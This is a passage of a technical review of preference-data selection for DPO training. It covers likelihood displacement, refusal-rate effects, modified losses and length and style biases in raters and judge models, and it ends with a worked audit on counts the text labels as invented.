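In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. This is the No-over-Never situation with whole sentences, since subtracting one refusal from another cancels most of what makes them refusals. When the researchers trained only on these pairs, refusal rates fell much as they had on the full dataset. The rates also fell after training only on pairs with two non-refusals, but that is less surprising because those pairs contain no examples of refusing.

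Filtering by CHES prevented the damage. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores, and DPO on these raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. They also tried the full dataset with a supervised term added to the loss, which rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely. This also stopped the fall, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering.

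The filter discards at least 85% of the data, and it is unclear how much of its success is due to the hidden states. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low CHES scores, but a developer could pick out those pairs from the judge's marks without CHES. The paper doesn't compare its filter with this simpler rule, only with the supervised term and a set of human-labelled responses. The mixed pairs also have by far the largest quality gap on the one trait the training was meant to improve. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that DPO on two refusals can do harm, but weaker evidence that their similarity does the harm independently of the small quality gap between them.

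### Filtering on general instructions

Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, and they left open whether their filter would help there. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested the filter on UltraFeedback with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPOP adds a penalty to DPO when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

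| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| DPO, CHES filter keeps 90% | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| DPO, CHES filter keeps 50% | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| DPOP | 4.53 | 4.04 |

Every remedy did worse than plain DPO. The filter may have done worse simply because it left fewer pairs to train on, since the comparison has no run that removes the same number at random. Pang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method and may have tuned the alternatives less carefully. But the result fits the view that displacement does little harm on such data. If so, a developer who filters gains little from the extra computation. Computing the scores took about 50 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 40 minutes for the training.

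MixDPO runs DPO on the easy pairs, then trains the model to imitate only the chosen responses from the hard pairs. This raised the length-controlled win rate to 14.42%, but the model did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard (16.6% against 20.4%).

"Hard" here means that the two responses have similar ratings, not necessarily similar text. On UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues found that pairs with a larger embedding distance tended to have a smaller difference in ratings. This is the opposite of the relationship hoped for in *REAL*, though they compared pairs across prompts and used only one encoder. When they selected hard pairs by embedding distance instead, the length-controlled win rate was 8.75%, slightly below plain DPO, and the raw win rate was 19.13%, slightly above it. Their best result therefore provides little evidence about how to treat pairs that are close in meaning.

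### Explanations that don't start from similarity

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind PLC-DPO) attributes the problem to the shape of the DPO loss. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising only the chosen probability, to 0.9, increases the log of their ratio by 0.8. Lowering the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.2 and the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.001 increases it by 3.9. The chosen probability can't exceed 1, but the log-ratio can grow without limit as the rejected probability approaches 0. DPO can therefore reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected probability towards 0, whatever happens to the chosen one.

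This explains why DPO permits displacement but not why it affects only some pairs. The two accounts are compatible, because a rejected response that is becoming less probable also tends to have a longer gradient, and that is when similarity starts to do harm. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a related analysis which found that DPO mainly lowers the probability of rejected responses and depends heavily on the fine-tuned model it starts from.

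Other pairs in the dataset can also cause displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. With many pairs, these side effects interfered with one another, and the paper suggests this may cause displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token answers, a pair from another prompt can lower the probability of a chosen response even if the two pairs don't contradict each other. A filter that scores each pair separately can't detect these interactions.

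### Objectives that hold up the chosen response

If displacement comes from the loss, a developer might prefer to change the loss and keep the close pairs. Adding a supervised term with weight α adds α‖g(a)‖² to the change in the chosen response's log-probability. This amount is never negative, so a large enough α always stops the log-probability from falling. But the DPO gradient on the chosen response has a weight of at most β, which shrinks as the model learns the preference, while α stays constant. With common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised weight is at least ten times the DPO weight. In an example that Cho and colleagues plot, the loss behaves like plain DPO when α is 0.1 or less, works well at 1, and moves the model far from the reference at 10.

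DPOP's penalty is weaker than it looks. With a penalty weight of 5, a drop in the rejected response's probability by a factor of 2⁶ = 64 offsets a halving of the chosen response's probability. That drop is only 4.2 in log-probability, which is small for a long response.

Cho and colleagues propose to limit how much the model can reduce its loss by making the rejected response less likely. Their loss replaces the rejected response's probability, π(b), with the mixture λπ(b) + (1 − λ)π₀(b), where π₀(b) is its original probability. This mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π₀(b), so as long as the loss keeps falling, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ times its original probability. With λ = 0.5, a chosen response that starts at 0.4 stays at 0.2 or above. The proof covers only a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the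 guarantee doesn't hold for those pairs.

There is some evidence that such objectives make close pairs more useful. CLAIR's light revisions did better under APO-zero than under plain DPO, and PCPO's largest gains came with a loss that includes a supervised term. This protection probably matters most in mathematics, because few solutions to a problem are correct. When a correct solution loses probability, most of that probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

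But these objectives protect one exact text. A refusal with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion, and nearly all the model's refusals are worded differently. Keeping that one text's probability steady doesn't guarantee that the other refusals stay as likely. Conversely, Llama's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 without harm because other forms of "yes" took its place. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), which proposes another modified loss, tracks the chosen responses' log-probabilities at checkpoints throughout training. Any developer can do the same with almost no extra computation, because DPO already computes these values. If they fall, the developer should sample new answers to prompts outside the training set to see where the probability went.

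## When distance selects for length and style instead of quality

Changing the loss doesn't help if the labels favour something other than quality. A rule that picks distant responses often picks ones that differ in length or layout, and raters, judge models and reward models tend to be biased towards particular lengths or layouts. Labels on these pairs can therefore be consistent but contain little information about quality.

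### Length puts limits on edit distance

An insertion or deletion changes a text's length by one token, and a substitution leaves it the same. Turning an 80-token response into a 400-token one therefore takes at least 320 edits, whatever the two responses contain. Edit distance also can't exceed the length of the longer text, so for two texts of m and n tokens,

|m − n| ≤ edit distance ≤ max(m, n).

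The table applies these limits to four invented responses to one prompt.

| Lengths in tokens | Smallest possible distance | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 220 | 140 | 220 |
| 80 and 240 | 160 | 240 |
| 80 and 400 | 320 | 400 |
| 220 and 240 | 20 | 240 |
| 220 and 400 | 180 | 400 |
| 240 and 400 | 160 | 400 |

The farthest pair must include the 400-token response, because no pair without it can reach a distance of 320. The other response will usually be the 80-token one. A response of intermediate length can take its place only if it shares very little wording with the longest.

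Sampling more answers per prompt makes the problem worse because the length gap between the longest and shortest answers grows. If answer lengths for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 tokens, two random answers differ by 90 tokens on average. The average gap between the longest and shortest answers is 186 tokens with five samples and 283 with sixteen.

Even if we divide by the longer length, the distance between the 80- and 400-token responses is at least 0.8, while the distance between two responses of equal length can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

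### Refusals, lists and changes of language

Embedding distance depends less directly on length, but it can select for other outliers. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a prompt are refusals. A random pair contains one refusal and one real answer 18% of the time, while a set of sixteen samples contains at least one of each 81% of the time. If refusals lie far from everything else, the farthest-pair rule will choose a mixed pair from every such set. The same arithmetic applies to an occasional numbered list among prose answers, or an occasional Spanish answer among English ones.

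Whether this does harm depends on the prompt. If someone asks for help building a weapon, what matters is whether the model refuses, so pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal were probably the useful ones in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. For a question about a tax deadline, the same kind of pair teaches the model only to answer, which it already does 90% of the time.

Such extremes also poorly predict what people prefer overall. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a modest preference for longer responses in human preference data, and only a weak link between preference and refusals. Neither length nor similarity alone could separate chosen from rejected responses.

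### Higher agreement without a difference in quality

Suppose raters treat every 100 extra tokens as if they added 0.5 to a response's quality on the Bradley-Terry scale. If two equally good responses differ by 20 tokens, raters choose the longer one 52% of the time, and two raters agree 50% of the time. If the responses differ by 320 tokens, raters choose the longer one 83% of the time, and two raters agree 72% of the time.

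A developer who converted that 72% into an error rate would get 17%, although neither response is better.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar problem in judge models. They tested 21 judges on existing benchmarks and ran some of the judges several times on the same items. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had test-retest reliability above 0.95, so they nearly always repeated their verdicts. But when each pair appeared in both orders, the first response's share of wins differed from 50% by 12.5 points for Gemini and 19.2 points for Qwen.

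Presenting each pair in both orders cancels a position bias. It does nothing about length, because the longer response is longer in either position.

### Length, format and tone bias in reward models and judge models

To measure a bias, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in one feature and little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs by having a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer (length, use of lists, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness) and then rewrite the exaggerated version back to normal. They compared the two rewritten versions, rather than one of them with the original, so that changes caused by rewriting itself wouldn't count as part of the bias. Three people, four reward models and three judge models judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

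The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed most often on vagueness and jargon, at over 50%. Judge models preferred the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

In the pairs that tested lists, reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, so people must have preferred the list in roughly three quarters of them or more. That makes the result for lists less alarming than it looks, since lists may make many answers easier to read.

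The biases seem to come partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data behind the four reward models, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the controlled pairs, the amount of the exaggerated feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. But the data probably don't explain everything, because annotators favored jargon only slightly, yet it produced some of the worst disagreement.

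The evidence on length bias in judge models is conflicting. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. They conclude that this bias has become small. However, the test used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length. If better answers tend to be longer, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, so a value near zero is hard to interpret.

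*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges prefer answers padded with filler. On a measure where 0 means no preference, the judges it calls Pro, Flash and Llama favoured the padded versions (+0.24 to +0.44). Claude slightly favoured the shorter versions (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). Because judges can lean in opposite directions, a developer has to test the one that will produce the labels.

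Scoring responses against a checklist doesn't necessarily prevent selection for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the checklist weight. Longer responses tended to meet more of these criteria. Criteria that require something to be absent, such as errors or repetition, carried little weight.

### What a model learns from the differences

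Huang and Goyal examined which differences a model learns from its training pairs. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify the three most prominent features that differ between two responses and, where it made sense, to label which response was better on each. They classed 11 features, such as helpfulness and correctness, as relevant and another 21, such as tone, humour and writing style, as irrelevant. They counted a difference as desired if the feature was relevant and the chosen response was better on it.

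The researchers did this for 200 pairs from each training set. They then compared 200 of the trained model's answers to AlpacaEval prompts with answers from the model before training. The table shows the percentages for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

| Training pairs | Relevant, in the pairs | Desired, in the pairs | Relevant, learned | Desired, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2's own responses | 63.83 | 41.83 | 53.75 | 29.81 |
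| Gemma and Mistral, reward model decides | 61.75 | 39.92 | 53.31 | 28.66 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 62.50 | 36.33 | 52.22 | 18.83 |

When the labels depended only on the source model, 36.33% of the differences in the training pairs were desired, compared with only 18.83% of the differences the model learned. The drop was much smaller for the other two datasets.

The table doesn't quite support the conclusion that the model had learned style instead of quality. Irrelevant features made up a similar share of what it learned from all three datasets, at 48% for the fixed labels and 46–47% for the other two. But the relevant differences were more often improvements with LLaMA-2's own responses (55%) than with the fixed labels (36%). In the remaining cases, the answers had become worse or GPT-4o-mini named no better response.

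GPT-4o-mini always named three features, however many ways two responses differed, so the percentages describe which differences stand out, not how much the responses differ. Verbosity counted as relevant, and the prompt gave less verbosity as an example of being better, so an answer could improve on this feature by leaving out something useful. Presentation counted as irrelevant, although a good layout can help the reader. Each figure rests on about 600 named features, which gives a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the fall to 18.83% is clear, but the difference between 39.92% and 36.33% could be chance. GPT-4o-mini also judged the benchmarks in the paper, so any bias it has would affect both these percentages and the benchmark results.

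A simpler analysis gives more direct evidence about style. The researchers calculated each token's average share of a response, then identified the tokens whose share rose most after training on the fixed labels. They counted five of the top ten as emojis, and most of the others were asterisks for bold text and bullet points. The same kinds of token were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's. However, the only "emoji" the paper names is the code for a line break, so part of this change was in layout. The average length of the model's answers on AlpacaEval also fell from 1,502 to 1,166.

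A model can learn surface features even when the preference labels are correct. In another test, Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2 on 6,725 school mathematics problems, using solutions written by people as the chosen responses and the model's own solutions as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. The human solutions contained more digits, and the trained model learned to write more digits, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations.

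To test length bias, Afzali and colleagues picked the pairs with the largest differences in length and labelled the longer response as chosen. When these biased labels made up 30% of the data, the model trained with DPO gave answers averaging 407 tokens, and 57% of them were longer than the starting model's. At 50%, the average was 418 tokens and 61% were longer. With 150 test prompts, the 57% and 61% figures each have a standard error of about 4 points, so raising the proportion of biased labels from 30% to 50% made no clear difference. Without a run on unbiased labels, we can't tell how much the first 30% lengthened the answers.

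The same experiment shows how a judge can hide the problem. A variant of DPO designed for noisy labels produced the longest answers, averaging 450 and 472 tokens, and had the highest win rates with GPT-4 as the judge, 57% and 58%. GPT-4 may have preferred those answers because they were better or because they were longer.

Responses can also become longer and more repetitive as their quality improves. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a model to reconstruct a text from another model's hidden state. They scored each reconstruction partly by whether a separate model could answer questions from it. In one setup, the score for recovered information rose from 0.389 to 0.624 over four rounds. The average reconstruction also grew from 29 to 48 words, and the share of highly repetitive ones rose from 1.5% to 36.6%, even though the researchers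 never allowed such a repetitive text to be the chosen response.

### Checks for a distance rule

The easiest check is to count how often the chosen response is the longer one. A share above half is normal, since always picking the longer response matched 65% of users' choices in the Chatbot Arena test by Chang and colleagues. It is a bad sign if the share is much higher among pairs selected by distance than among random pairs from the same responses.

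A developer can also try to predict the labels from length alone, fitting a simple model on half the pairs and testing it on the other half. Unlike counting how often the longer response is preferred, this can detect a preference that reverses for very long answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that a program can count, including line breaks, bold markers, exclamation marks and the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt. If a predictor using only such features matches the labels about as often as a second rater does, the labels may reflect little besides those features.

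Rater agreement is more informative if the developer first groups pairs by the difference in length between their two responses. If agreement rises with distance overall but not within these groups, the rule is selecting for differences in length, and the higher agreement is not evidence that it selects for differences in quality.

The most direct check is to have new raters label the same pair after a language model has rewritten both responses in plain sentences, keeping every fact and step but removing repetition, headings, flattery and emojis. Some labels would change anyway, so the developer also needs a comparison group of pairs that raters label again without any rewriting. If far fewer labels stay the same in the rewritten group, this suggests that the original labels depended on length or style. Someone must also check that the rewriting hasn't removed content, particularly from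 long answers.

The developer can also count the prompts on which a second measure selects the same pair. Zhao and colleagues did this for different reward formulas, using 30,000 texts with eight candidate reconstructions each. Formulas with slightly different weights selected the same chosen and rejected responses for 97.8% of the texts on which both produced a pair. Dropping one of two question-answering scores reduced agreement to 60.2%. Replacing both with a score for matching names and numbers reduced the figure to 14.2%. Random choices would agree about 1.8% of the time.

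If two distance measures rarely select the same pair, the dataset depends mainly on which measure the developer chose. Even high agreement may only mean that both measures respond to length. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the comparison shows how similar two datasets are, not which one trains the better model.

The last check is therefore to train a second model on random pairs that took the same amount of labelling. If each selected pair had two labels, the random set can contain twice as many pairs with one label each. The selection rule fails if the model trained on its pairs is no better than the one trained on random pairs, or is better only because it writes longer answers. Zhao and colleagues ran a related test with BERTScore as the reward. Training did not improve the model's score for conveying the gist of a text, which went from 0.254 to 0.247. With a reward based on questions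 about the gist, that score reached 0.363, although BERTScore fell.

A judge or reward model can also be tested on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs, in which the longer response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A model that favors longer, more formatted responses will score below 50% on these pairs. Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 100%, because selecting pairs with unexpected labels also selects labeling mistakes. Suppose that, before this selection, the longer response is better in 70 of every 100 pairs and 15% of labels are wrong. People would then prefer the shorter response in 36 pairs, and 10 or 11 of those labels would be wrong, so a perfect judge would match about 71% of them.

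### An audit with invented counts

The counts in this example are invented. A developer samples eight responses to each of 400 prompts. For every prompt, two raters independently label the pair with the largest edit distance and a random pair, which takes 1,600 labels in total. The table groups the pairs by the longer response's length divided by the shorter one's.

| Length ratio | Random pairs | Raters agree | Farthest pairs | Raters agree |
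|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.25 | 180 | 101 (56%) | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| 1.25 to 2 | 160 | 106 (66%) | 120 | 80 (67%) |
| Over 2 | 60 | 48 (80%) | 240 | 192 (80%) |
| All | 400 | 255 (64%) | 400 | 294 (74%) |

In the bottom row, agreement is 64% for random pairs and 74% for the farthest pairs, which implies that the error rate falls from 24% to 16%. The whole gain comes from choosing four times as many pairs in which one response is more than twice as long as the other. Within each length-ratio group, agreement barely differs between the farthest and random pairs. If the farthest pairs had the same mix of length ratios as the random ones, their agreement would be about 63%.

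The remaining checks on the farthest pairs give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The chosen response is the longer one | 281 of 400 (70%), against 236 of 400 (59%) for random pairs |
| A predictor using length and layout matches held-out labels | 146 of 200 (73%) |
| The label stays the same after rewriting (length ratio over 2) | 58 of 100 |
| The label stays the same without rewriting (length ratio over 2) | 79 of 100 |
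| Cosine similarity selects the same pair | 88 of 400 (22%) |
| Pairing the longest response with the shortest selects the same pair | 252 of 400 (63%) |

The predictor matches the labels about as often as a second rater does. Rewriting the responses removes most of the raters' consistency above chance. Without rewriting, 79 of 100 labels stay the same, compared with 58 after rewriting and 50 if labels were coin flips. Edit distance here mostly measures length, and takes more computation than measuring it directly. A rule that uses only length selects the same pair on 63% of prompts, while random choice among the 28 possible pairs would do so on fewer than 4%.

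The developer then trains one model on the farthest pairs and another on random pairs, with 5,000 labels each. On 500 test prompts, the farthest-pair model beats the starting model 61% of the time and the random-pair model 58%, but the farthest-pair model writes answers that are 40% longer. When the developer compares only answers of about the same length as the starting model's, the farthest-pair model wins on 52% of 200 prompts and the random-pair model on 55% of 320. These samples are too small to show that the farthest pairs did worse, but the results give no reason to keep choosing pairs this way. The developer could next try choosing distant pairs only among responses of similar length, and repeat the audit.

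### What length matching removes by mistake

Some responses are longer because they are complete. *Judging the Judges* also tested pairs in which one answer was a cut-off version of the other, and every judge usually preferred the complete one, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. A filter that requires similar lengths would discard such pairs, even though their labels are among the most reliable. In the invented audit, requiring a length ratio under 1.25 would remove 220 of the 400 random pairs.

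People can also have good reasons to prefer longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length bias but acknowledges that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero. Raters often value explanations with supporting evidence, and some users ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which balancing response lengths in the data weakened the link between length and reward but reduced overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

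Correcting for a bias can also go too far or shift the bias to another feature. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs of overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias. Its adjustment changed the scores of long responses by up to 20% and, in one case, raised the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one superficial feature makes training exploit others. A developer who matches pairs for length should therefore repeat the checks for layout and tone, since the most distant remaining pairs will differ greatly in some other way.

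Rules that favour close pairs also select for similar length, whether or not the developer decided to match for it. DCRM divides by edit distance, so a pair whose better answer is 320 tokens longer has its score divided by at least 321, even if all the extra text is useful. Pairs of similar length will usually score higher.

How a developer controls style also matters. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images and tended to write too much. Telling it to be concise lowered its average score on the researchers' own benchmark from 59.48 to 52.36. Its perception score hardly changed, but its knowledge and reasoning scores fell by about 11 and 9 points. The researchers then sampled concise answers, scored them against a checklist written for each question, and trained the model on the resulting pairs,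 which raised the average to 61.01. Short answers could therefore score well, but the model needed training to keep the important content in them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also keep pairs regardless of length. They add pairs in which the exaggerated version of a response is rejected, so the reward model learns to penalise padding specifically. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained, and performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same.

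A developer with existing pairs of unequal length can rewrite the responses, label them again, and keep the pairs whose labels don't change. One new label is weak evidence about a pair, because half of all arbitrary labels would match it by chance. Requiring two independent new labels to match the original reduces that share to a quarter but doubles the number of new labels per pair.
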